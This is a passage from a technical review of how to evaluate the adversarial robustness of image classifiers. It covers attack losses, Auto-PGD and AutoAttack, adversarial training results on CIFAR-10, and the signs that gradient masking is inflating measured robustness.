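| Probability margin | −0.96 | −1 after rounding |

The probability margin loss has the same weakness as cross-entropy because it also depends on the softmax. This matters little on ordinary adversarially trained networks, which have small gaps between logits, but it makes the probability margin a poor choice for testing an unfamiliar defence.

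No loss is best on every network. Across the models that Croce and Hein tried, CW left robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower. But on Neural Level Sets, Yu and Xu measured a robust accuracy of 40.07% with CW and 45.10% with DLR. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, CW (52.07%) and DLR (52.81%) were both slightly weaker attacks than plain cross-entropy (51.56%), while MIFPE reached 49.84%. Yu and Xu attribute this to the logits that CW and DLR leave out.

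MIFPE also helps when leads are small. On one network whose leads were all below 1, it lowered measured accuracy from 61.43% to 53.85%. Yu and Xu attribute this to rounding errors too, but in another of their experiments, on a network with leads below 10, PGD's result hardly changed between 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. If rounding were the cause, 64-bit arithmetic should have made PGD stronger. A likelier explanation is that rescaling changes how much weight the loss gives each wrong class. When all the logits are close together, following the cross-entropy gradient raises every wrong class about equally. Stretching the logits concentrates the gradient on the wrong class with the highest logit.

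Yu and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed $T = 1$ with a value recomputed at every step. This usually improved on MIFPE by less than 0.1 points on CIFAR-10. With only 100 steps, the attack came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on 14 of 15 CIFAR-10 networks. On the remaining network, trained with MMA, accuracy was 47.05% under this attack and 39.76% under AutoAttack.

### Trying each wrong class in turn

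Networks like that one are the reason to run targeted attacks even when any error counts. An untargeted loss follows whichever wrong class is ahead at the moment, and the attack can get stuck near a class it will never reach. The evaluator can instead run one attack for each of several wrong classes and count the image as broken if any of them succeeds. For a target class $t$, the DLR loss becomes

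$$L_{\text{DLR-T}} = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - a}$$

where $a$ is the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits. The denominator has to change because, with the old one, the loss would be stuck at −1 whenever the target was the third-highest class. The new one needs at least four classes.

Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs, one for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, with an untargeted attack that had five restarts. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted runs gave lower accuracy for 35 of 36 models. The difference was usually 1 to 5 points, but it was 8.5 points on an MMA-trained network (50.26% untargeted, 41.74% targeted) and more than 11 on three other models. On MNIST, the untargeted attack more often gave the lower accuracy.

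### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD (APGD) is Croce and Hein's version of PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with very large steps to explore the allowed region and halves them when progress slows. The user chooses only the number of steps, `N`:

```
step = 2 * eps
x_old = starting point
x = project(x_old + step * sign(gradient at x_old))
best = whichever of x_old and x has the higher loss
for k = 1 to N - 1:
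    z = project(x + step * sign(gradient at x))
    x_new = project(x + 0.75 * (z - x) + 0.25 * (x - x_old))
    if loss(x_new) > loss(best): best = x_new
    x_old = x
    x = x_new
    if k is a checkpoint and progress is too slow:
        step = step / 2
        x = best
```

Here `project` includes both kinds of clipping from the plain PGD loop. For an L2 budget, the normalised gradient replaces the sign.

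**Momentum** damps the zigzags that large steps cause. An ordinary PGD step would land at the point `z`. The attack moves three-quarters of the way to `z` and adds a quarter of its previous movement.

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6 points. With 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

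**Tests for halving.** At a checkpoint, the attack halves its step size if either of these is true:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Between steps 22 and 41, for example, at least 15 of the 19 steps must have raised it.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

Each time the attack halves its step size, it returns to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there. For a budget of 8/255, the first step is 16/255, and seven halvings reduce it to 0.125/255.

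Because the checkpoints depend on `N`, a 1,000-step run explores for longer than a 100-step run and is not just a continuation of it. The longer run's loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and at three step sizes, on 43 models. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. With CW and DLR, it did so on 37 and 35. The average robust accuracies put this in proportion:

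| Loss | Best single PGD version | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| CW | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing the cross-entropy loss lowered average robust accuracy by 4 to 5 points, and replacing the fixed step size lowered it by 1 to 2. Where PGD was clearly the stronger attack, it usually worked best with an extreme step size of $2\varepsilon$. With steps that large, PGD is effectively a random search loosely guided by the gradient, and Croce and Hein suspect that those defences had distorted the loss surface.

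*AttackBench*, which now covers 102 attacks, also ranks Auto-PGD among the best, according to *Evaluating the Evaluators*. Auto-PGD's score on the benchmark differed widely between two libraries.

### What is in AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order with fixed settings. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

1. **APGD-CE** is untargeted Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, run once for 100 steps. It breaks the easy images cheaply.
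2. **APGD-T** is Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, run for 100 steps against each of nine wrong classes.
3. **FAB-T** looks for the smallest change that causes an error. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as if it were flat, moves the image onto it, and then pulls the result back towards the original. It also takes 100 steps for each of nine classes.
4. **Square** uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image, keeps a change if the scores move the right way, and makes the squares smaller over time. It may query the model 5,000 times per image.

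Combining the four attacks protects against the failure of any one. In Croce and Hein's tests, the largest gap between an attack and the best of the four on any single model was under 12 percentage points for APGD-T, 59 for FAB-T, 70 for Square and 89 for APGD-CE. Different attacks also break different images. On one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was 31.19% under the best single attack and 29.35% under all four together.

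*Less is More?* by Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured what each stage adds on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table shows robust accuracy after each stage for an adversarially trained network and for one that relies on masked gradients for its defence. The times are cumulative and apply to the first network.

| After stage | Adversarially trained | Masked gradients | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 71.4% | 34.4% | 73 s |
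| APGD-T | 67.8% | 23.3% | 556 s |
| FAB-T | 67.8% | 23.3% | 1,257 s |
| Square | 67.8% | 13.7% | 2,452 s |

On the adversarially trained network, the last two attacks took more than three-quarters of the time and broke no further images. Two other adversarially trained networks gave almost the same result. Melis and colleagues conclude that the extra computation isn't worthwhile for such models. That is true if the evaluator already knows that the gradients are sound. On the other network, Square lowered accuracy by nearly 10 more points, a sign that the gradients may not be sound. Square was also at least as strong as any of the other three attacks on all nine of Croce and Hein's MNIST models.

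### How far AutoAttack lowered published figures

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The largest drop was for an MNIST defence, whose robust accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero.

Adversarially trained networks lost much less robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and drops of 2 to 5 points were typical. AutoAttack failed to lower the published figure in only one case, where its result was 0.03 points higher. That defence's original evaluation used 180 restarts of 200 steps each, far more than AutoAttack uses.

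For defences with random components, Croce and Hein averaged each Auto-PGD gradient over 20 draws and left out FAB. All nine results were lower than the published ones, seven by more than 10 points.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not a final one. Its robustness estimates are badly wrong for some defences, such as the classifier in the first section that pools predictions from several of its own layers.

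### Cheaper and slightly stronger attacks

AutoAttack is slow on large networks. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it takes about 115 and 177 hours on two leading CIFAR-10 models, using one older data-centre GPU. The paper introduces an attack that temporarily lets the perturbation exceed the budget.

With a budget of 8/255, the perturbation may reach 12/255 during the first ten steps. The limit then returns to 8/255, except for a single step at 4/255 that moves the attack away from its current position. The cycle repeats every 30 steps, and the excess over 8/255 is halved each time. At every step, the program clips a copy of the image to the true budget and tests that copy, so every success it reports is within the budget.

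The new attack broke more images than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 models. It needed about 38 times fewer forward passes (runs of the network) and 16 times fewer backward passes (gradient computations). On most models the gain was only 0.1 to 0.2 points, but it was consistent. On one network, the new attack broke 18 images that AutoAttack had missed, and AutoAttack still failed on ten of them after 100 more tries with different random seeds.

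Relaxing the budget accounts for little of the attack's speedup. When Pan and colleagues switched off that step alone, measured accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.3 points, to roughly the same level as under AutoAttack, on the three CIFAR-10 models they tested this way. Most of the speedup must come from trying fewer target classes, stopping at the first success, restarting only on images that were nearly misclassified, and omitting a gradient-free stage. Without that stage, the attack can't reveal gradient masking the way Square can.

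Xie and colleagues built an attack around the probability-margin loss. The gradient of this loss is $p_y$ times the gradient that pushes away from the correct class, plus $p_{\max}$ times the gradient that pulls towards the strongest wrong class. The attack uses only one of the loss's two terms for the first 25 of its 100 steps, then uses both. It came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on all 29 leading models they tested, in about 3% of AutoAttack's time. Adding targeted Auto-PGD made it stronger than AutoAttack on every model, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in a quarter of the time.

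A still simpler idea is to switch losses during the run. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, April 2026) presents a version of Auto-PGD that uses cross-entropy for the initial gradient and DLR after that. A refined version adds a few early steps that move away from an unpromising class, the tenth most likely. Using DLR first and then cross-entropy was much weaker. The refined version came within 0.2 points of targeted Auto-PGD on 11 of 12 networks and within 0.7 on the other. With a single restart, it took about a seventh of the time.

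These studies share one test network, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with 92.44% clean accuracy, so their results can go side by side:

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Gradient steps per image | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 70.31% | up to 100 | Xie and colleagues |
| Auto-PGD, untargeted DLR | 68.23% | up to 100 | Al-Najjar and Jelasity |
| Auto-PGD, switching losses | 67.44% | up to 100 | Al-Najjar and Jelasity |
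| Probability-margin attack | 67.33% | up to 100 | Xie and colleagues |
| AutoAttack | 67.31% | 1,322 on average, plus Square's queries | Pan and colleagues |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 67.29% | up to 900 | Al-Najjar and Jelasity |
| Constraint relaxation | 67.21% | 72 on average | Pan and colleagues |
| Probability margin plus targeted Auto-PGD | 67.20% | up to 1,000 | Xie and colleagues |

Plain PGD overstates robustness by about 3 points here. The six strongest attacks are within 0.24 points of each other, or 24 of the 10,000 test images. The choice of test images alone gives each measured accuracy a standard error of about 0.5 points. So for an ordinary adversarially trained network, the main reason to use the newer attacks is that they take little compute.

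A classifier that mixes a robust network with a standard one was the exception in both comparisons with AutoAttack. Its accuracy was 0.7 points lower under constraint relaxation than under AutoAttack, and almost a full point lower under Xie and colleagues' combination of 17 attacks.

### What to run, and when to stop

A good first step that takes little compute is to run untargeted Auto-PGD for 100 steps with cross-entropy, and again with a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, such as DLR or MIFPE. If accuracy is more than about 10 points higher under cross-entropy, the attack is probably failing because of problems with the gradients rather than because the classifier is robust. Accuracy was 0.9 to 7.6 points higher under cross-entropy than under MIFPE on 18 of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks that Yu and Xu tested at or near the usual L∞ budget, and 39 points higher on Neural Level Sets.

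The next step is to run targeted Auto-PGD on the images the model still classifies correctly, with the nine highest-scoring wrong classes as targets. This step is the most likely to reveal a large error in the first result, as it did for the MMA-trained network. Constraint relaxation or the probability-margin attack can replace it during development, when an evaluator has to test many versions of a model.

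**Evaluators should run the complete AutoAttack before publishing.** Other researchers will compare their results with the robust accuracy it reports, and its Square attack provides a check that doesn't use gradients. If Square breaks more than a handful of images that the gradient attacks missed, running those attacks for more steps is unlikely to help, and the evaluator needs to find out what is wrong with the gradients.

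For an ordinary adversarially trained network, testing can stop when an attack with a different loss or search method lowers the accuracy by less than about 0.2 points. Further attacks add very little. On nine of ten leading CIFAR-10 models, accuracy under all 17 of Xie and colleagues' attacks combined was at most 0.18 points lower than under AutoAttack. This rule does not apply to defences with unusual components. Standard attacks can all fail on those for the same reason, so close agreement between them is weak evidence of robustness.

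## Testing adversarially trained classifiers

An adversarially trained classifier is usually the easiest defence to test, because it is an ordinary network with no extra part that blocks or randomises the gradient. Zhang and colleagues observe that every defence without mathematical guarantees has been broken, except those based on adversarial training. But training sometimes produces a network with misleading gradients, and the network at the top of RobustBench has an added component that no one has yet tested convincingly.

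### One round of training

The training program takes a batch of, say, 128 images and works through three steps:

1. It holds the weights fixed and runs PGD on each image, typically for about ten steps from a random start.
2. It computes the loss on the attacked images, using their correct labels, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights.
3. It moves the weights a small step against that gradient, discards the attacked images and fetches the next batch.

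Adversarial training with ten attack steps needs eleven gradient computations per weight update, compared with one in ordinary training. The weight update treats the attacked images as constants, although different weights would have produced different images. Mądry and colleagues use the weight gradient at the image with the highest loss as the gradient of the worst-case loss, so training quality depends on how close PGD comes to that image.

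The loss in step 2 can be low either because there are no adversarial examples near the image or because PGD missed them. Training doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it doesn't guarantee useful gradients. In practice, it is hard to make PGD fail when it takes ten steps from a random start, because the weights would have to shape the loss surface so that it fails from almost any starting point. Lowering the loss throughout the region around the image is probably easier for the network to learn.

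Experiments mostly support this. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD reached a far lower loss on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones. Stronger attacks break few additional images. When Xie and colleagues ran their 17 attacks in turn on a large CIFAR-10 network, 11 broke no new images, and each of the others after the first broke at most six new images out of 10,000.

### From 44% to 75%

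In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported 89% robust accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks. They published the code and invited others to attack both networks. AutoAttack later lowered the CIFAR-10 figure only slightly, to 44.04%.

Neural networks are still some way from secure on CIFAR-10, although Mądry and colleagues concluded that secure networks were "within reach". Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined the 98 networks that RobustBench listed for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in July 2026, none of them newer than 2024. Their average robust accuracy was 53.44%. The best network classified 93.6% of images correctly when they were clean and 75.28% under attack, so an attacker could still turn correct answers into errors on about 18 of every 100 images.

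The following networks mark the main advances. In a name like WideResNet-28-10, 28 is the number of layers and 10 is how many times wider the layers are than standard.

| Network | Year | What changed | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 2017 | PGD training | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2023 | Images from a better diffusion model | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | Same method, larger network | 70.69% |
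| WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | Larger still | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 2024 | Thresholding added after training | 75.28% |
| ViT-L/2, a vision transformer | 2025 | Different architecture, longer training | 74.97% |

### More images and larger networks

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a network can learn to resist attacks on those without becoming equally robust on new ones. Synthetic images help with this. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, drew on 50 million pictures from a diffusion model and varied their share of the training data. They measured robust accuracy with 40 steps of PGD:

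| Share of synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

A network trained without any real photographs was almost 17 points more robust than one trained only on real photographs. The gain would probably be smaller for a WideResNet, which needs less data than a transformer. The PGD figures are also a little high, since a similar network scored about 71% under AutoAttack.

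Larger networks help too, as Mądry and colleagues found in 2017. Moving from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 added 3.4 points. Among the transformers, a larger model scored 0.9 points higher than a smaller one trained for the same number of passes through the data. Tripling the passes improved the smaller model by 1.2 points. Going from 71.31% to 74.97% took both a larger model and five times as many passes.

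In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the WideResNet-94-16, fitted curves for how robust accuracy grows with model size, data and compute. The curves level off at about 90%. They estimate that people would also classify only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because some no longer look like their original class. If so, the 8/255 budget, which is assumed to preserve every image's true label, allows changes that alter some of them, and part of the remaining gap to 100% comes from this flaw in the test. The other 15 points or so come from the classifier's own errors.

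### Training against a single step

Adversarial training takes much less computation with FGSM than with PGD, because FGSM needs one gradient per attack instead of ten. But FGSM checks only one point in the allowed region, so the network can learn to make that point harmless. Suppose the loss is 0.3 at the original image, 3.0 halfway to the FGSM point and 0.2 at the FGSM point. Training would use only the loss of 0.2, so the network would appear robust on this image. PGD, which takes small steps, would find the peak in between.

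This is called **catastrophic overfitting**, and it can happen suddenly during training. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, compare FGSM training with their own modified version on ImageNet. They started every network from ordinary pre-trained weights and tested it with a PGD attack of 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Budget | FGSM: clean | FGSM: robust | Modified: clean | Modified: robust |
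|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 54.72% | 38.21% | 53.18% | 37.94% |
| 4/255 | 48.50% | 25.86% | 48.42% | 28.35% |
| 6/255 | 48.55% | 0.08% | 48.61% | 19.79% |

Clean accuracy does not show whether FGSM training has produced a robust classifier. It is almost the same at perturbation sizes of 4/255 and 6/255, while robust accuracy falls from about 26% to almost nothing. Testing with FGSM would not reveal this drop either, because the network still resists that attack.

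Mehouachi and Jabari link the collapse to gradients that depend on only a few pixels. FGSM moves every colour value by the full budget, even where the gradient is close to zero and its sign is little more than noise. To measure how well this step matches the gradient $g$, they use the cosine of the angle between $g$ and its signs:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{d}\,\|g\|_2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of inputs and $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $g$. If all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient are the same size, the cosine is 1, a perfect match. If only 30 entries are nonzero and they are all the same size, the cosine is about 0.1, an angle of 84°. In their experiments, this measure dropped sharply just as the collapse began.

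The modified method is better evidence than the simultaneous drop, which doesn't show which change caused the other. The method moves pixels with small gradients less, and none of the networks trained with it collapsed, even after 200 epochs. But they were still less robust than their accuracy under PGD suggested. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy was 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, a gap of almost nine points, where two to five is typical.

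Anyone who uses single-step training should run a multi-step attack on a few hundred held-out images after every pass through the training data, and keep the weights from before any collapse in accuracy under that attack. They should still test the final network with AutoAttack.

### When a better score means a worse model

Multi-step training can go wrong as well. TRADES, one of the most widely used methods, minimises a loss with two terms:

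$$\text{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \text{KL}\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image. The second penalises any change in the network's output under attack, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The training attack searches for an input that changes the output, without using the correct label. The network can keep the second term low either by being stable or by having gradients that don't help the attack find such an input.

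Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with identical settings but different random seeds. These are two of the results:

| Test | Normal run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| APGD-CE alone | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| Square alone | 24.26% | 12.15% |
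| All of AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

The unstable network has higher accuracy than the normal one on clean images and under ten-step PGD, but only half the normal network's accuracy under AutoAttack. A developer who trained several networks and kept the one with the best PGD score would choose the wrong one. On the unstable network, Square broke far more images than any of the gradient attacks, a clear sign that the gradients were misleading. Even replacing ten-step PGD with Auto-PGD would have raised suspicion, because it lowered accuracy by half a point on the normal network and by more than nine points on the unstable one.

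To see how common this is, Li and colleagues trained ten networks for each of several settings. They counted a network as unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under ten-step PGD than under Square. With a learning rate of 0.1, the counts were:

| $\beta$ | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
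| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

A lower learning rate also helped. With $\beta = 3$ and batches of 128, cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the count from ten to zero. The problem was less common on CIFAR-10, which has fewer classes.

Both the training settings and the random seed affect whether a TRADES network masks its gradients. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review with an accompanying test program, attributes the masking to particular settings, but at $\beta = 3$ with batches of 256, the seed alone determined whether it occurred. A robustness test on one TRADES network is therefore weak evidence about another trained with the same recipe, and each network that someone intends to use needs its own test.

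The training log can give early warning that adversarial training is becoming unstable. In the unstable run that Li and colleagues examined most closely, accuracy was sometimes higher on attacked training images than on clean ones, which should not happen if the attack is working. They also tracked how much further the loss could rise if the attack continued in a straight line from its end point. This measure should be close to zero when an attack has finished, but it jumped when the instability began. Some runs later recovered without intervention. Li and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the training images whenever the measure gets too high.

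Wu and colleagues also trained their transformer with TRADES at $\beta = 3$, but with batches of 1,024. Their 74.97% comes from AutoAttack, which includes Square, so a failure as large as the one in the unstable run would have shown up.

### The thresholding step behind the record

RobustBench's top entry is the WideResNet-94-16 with a component called MeanSparse, which Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) add after training. A network computes many intermediate values, called features, on the way to its logits. MeanSparse replaces any feature $a$ that is close to its average $\mu$ with the average itself:

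$$S(a) = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a - \mu| \le T \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the average is 0.20 and the threshold $T$ is 0.10, a feature of 0.25 becomes 0.20, and a feature of 0.35 stays the same. Amini and colleagues argue that small variations around the average matter little for classification but can help an attacker, so removing them blocks part of the attack and lowers clean accuracy only slightly. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to 75.28%, a gain of 157 test images.

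The thresholding also makes the gradient through a feature zero wherever the component replaces that feature with its average, because small changes to the feature then have no effect on the output. But if an attack pushes the feature from 0.29 to 0.31, the output jumps from 0.20 to 0.31, and the gradient at 0.29 doesn't reflect that jump. Gradients still pass normally through features outside the threshold, so PGD works to some extent, but it may miss attacks that depend on pushing features across the threshold.

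MeanSparse may have gained the extra 1.57 points by removing adversarial examples or by making some of them harder to find. Amini and colleagues tried an adaptive attack, one designed for their defence, but only on a much smaller network, a ResNet-18. It left 53.56% accuracy, while ordinary Auto-PGD left 50.37% on the same network. Because the adaptive attack was weaker than the standard one, its result can't establish which explanation is correct.

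Square doesn't show whether the gain is real either. On the normal TRADES network above, Square alone left accuracy 4 points higher than the full AutoAttack did. If it is similarly weak on the MeanSparse network, it could easily miss a false gain of 1.57 points.

A better test would keep the thresholding when running the network forwards and ignore it when computing gradients. This is a simple case of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It has worked against a related defence, stochastic activation pruning, which randomly drops features. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020) reports that a direct gradient attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded less than half the time, even with over 10,000 steps. When the attack ignored the dropping while computing gradients, the defence's accuracy fell to 0.1%.

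MeanSparse is unlikely to fail as badly as the pruning defence did, because its underlying network is already robust, whereas the pruning defence used an ordinary one. The doubt is mainly about whether MeanSparse's reported gain is real. No one outside the original team appears to have published an adaptive attack on it. Even if the gain were not real, the overall picture would barely change, because the transformer of Wu and colleagues comes within 0.31 points of the record without any thresholding.

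*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports that replacing the final layer of the plain WideResNet-94-16 raises robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowers clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. The new layer compares an image's features with a typical example of each class, which it computes partly from the other images in the same batch. The classifier's answer for one image can therefore depend on the rest of the batch, so a threat model would have to specify who chooses the other images.

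Wang acknowledges that the new layer masks gradients, and that an earlier version seemed robust only for that reason. Wang therefore attacks the classifier with the new layer replaced, first by the original final layer and then by a smoothed version of the new one, and tries the resulting images on the real classifier. Wang also runs Square on the real classifier. These precautions are sensible, but they leave the same doubt as with MeanSparse, because the gradient attacks never optimise against the exact classifier under test, and Square may be too weak to expose a false gain of 2.3 points. Wang also re-tests a MeanSparse network for ImageNet, but without an attack designed for the thresholding.

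## Checking whether the gradients mislead the attack

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients do not lead to adversarial examples that exist. The gradient may be too small, point the wrong way or contain too much noise, according to *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018). The unstable TRADES networks developed gradient masking during training. In other defences, it comes from a component that ordinary gradient computation can't handle. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls this "obfuscated gradients" and describes three forms.

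### Shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some step of the computation has jumps or is numerically unstable. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value up to the next multiple of 0.1. Values of 0.43 and 0.47 both become 0.5, so a tiny change to either has no effect and the gradient is zero. An attacker can still change the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6 by moving the original value from 0.49 to 0.51. Goodfellow describes a finer staircase, with 255 steps between 0 and 1, that leaves an ordinary 8-bit image unchanged but has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

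Defences with random steps produce stochastic gradients. Suppose the slope for one pixel is normally distributed across random draws, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. A single draw has the right sign only 54% of the time. The average of 100 draws has the right sign 84% of the time, and the average of 1,000 draws 99.9% of the time.

Vanishing or exploding gradients are typical of defences that run a network many times and feed each output back in as the next input. A gradient that halves on every pass is too small to store as a 32-bit floating-point number after 150 passes, and one that grows by a factor of 1.5 on every pass is too large after about 220.

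### Nine defences from one conference

To see how common this was, Athalye and colleagues examined the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They excluded two with mathematical guarantees and one that claimed only black-box robustness. They attacked each of the remaining nine under the threat model its designers had chosen, using 100 to 10,000 steps and adapting the attack to the defence.

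Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

| Defence | Form of masking | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros) | Shattered | 0% |
| Image transformations such as JPEG compression | Shattered, some also stochastic | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | Shattered | 5% |
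| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend (a purifier) | Vanishing | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (a purifier) | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | 15% |

The rows can't be compared with one another because the test sets and budgets differ. A 2020 erratum also corrected the row for stochastic activation pruning, because the study had tested a weakened version of it. The erratum's attack, described earlier, broke the real version, so the count is still seven.

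Thermometer encoding shows how gradient masking can also make adversarial training less effective. A network that used both had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 under attack with a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%, well below the 47% of adversarial training alone. The network had trained against an attack that the encoding weakened, so it did not learn to resist a strong one.

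### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspicious. Checking for them takes only a few more runs of standard attacks.

1. **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** PGD should do at least as well as FGSM. If FGSM breaks more images, PGD is probably stuck at a local maximum. Badly chosen steps can have the same effect, as they seem to have done with the network-traffic classifier described earlier, so the step size is the first thing to check.
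2. **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** A white-box attacker has all the information a black-box attacker has, and more. The white-box attack by the designers of thermometer encoding left 80% accuracy, but adversarial examples copied from another network left only 67%.
3. **An attack with no budget limit fails on some images.** Such an attacker could replace the picture with a plain grey square or with a photograph of another class, so the true robust accuracy is zero. Against Defense-GAN, an unlimited attack fooled even the weakest version only 30% of the time.
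4. **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.** Random points rarely hit an adversarial example, so if 100,000 of them include one and PGD found none, the gradient is giving PGD little help.
5. **A larger budget does not increase success.** The larger region contains the smaller one, so true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, and it normally falls a long way. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which tests classifiers for voting ballots, reports that Auto-PGD did not improve steadily with the budget on one network. On two others the gradient was zero, because the classifiers were so confident that the arithmetic rounded it away.

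Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, ran several of these comparisons on CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives robust accuracy for three of the networks. The first was trained on extra unlabelled images and has sound gradients. The other two were trained with Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, variants of adversarial training that mask the network's gradients. SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the classifier's scores.

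| Attack | Extra images | Adversarial Interpolation | Feature Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 59.0% | 73.5% | 67.5% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 33.0% | 70.0% | 61.5% |
| PGD, no limit | 0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| SPSA, 8/255 | 65.0% | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 57.0% | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Accuracy under AutoAttack was 2 points lower than under PGD on the sound network and about 30 points lower on the other two. The fifth sign was the clearest in advance. Doubling the budget lowered accuracy by 26 points on the sound network, but by only 3.5 on Adversarial Interpolation and 6 on Feature Scatter. The black-box comparison was almost useless here, since SPSA lowered accuracy by only half a point more than PGD on each masked network. The unlimited attack produced a warning sign for Adversarial Interpolation but not for Feature Scatter.

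The absence of one sign of masking does not rule masking out, though some papers treat it as evidence that robustness is real. *Fluently Lying* (2026), which tests an object detector, argues against masking partly because transfer attacks had almost no effect, but transfer attacks also fail when the substitute network is too different from the target. *Keep It Real* (2025), on defences that compress images to remove an attack, reasons that if a model fails at large perturbation budgets, its robustness at small ones is more likely to be real. Feature Scatter is a counterexample. Its accuracy falls to zero when the perturbation is unlimited, yet its robustness at 8/255 is overstated by nearly 30 points.

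Each sign is either present or absent, so Gomes also looked for a measure of degree. The most useful was the cosine similarity between the changes that FGSM and PGD make to the same image, which is 1 when the changes point in the same direction. It was between 0.65 and 0.77 for nine published defences with sound gradients, 0.48 for Feature Scatter and 0.45 for Adversarial Interpolation. But it was below 0.08 for two undefended networks, which PGD breaks completely. A low value is therefore worrying only in a network that withstands PGD, and it should be compared with the value for a sound network of the same architecture.

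### A defence that shows none of the signs

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case. Researchers still came to treat passing it as sufficient. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that did so.

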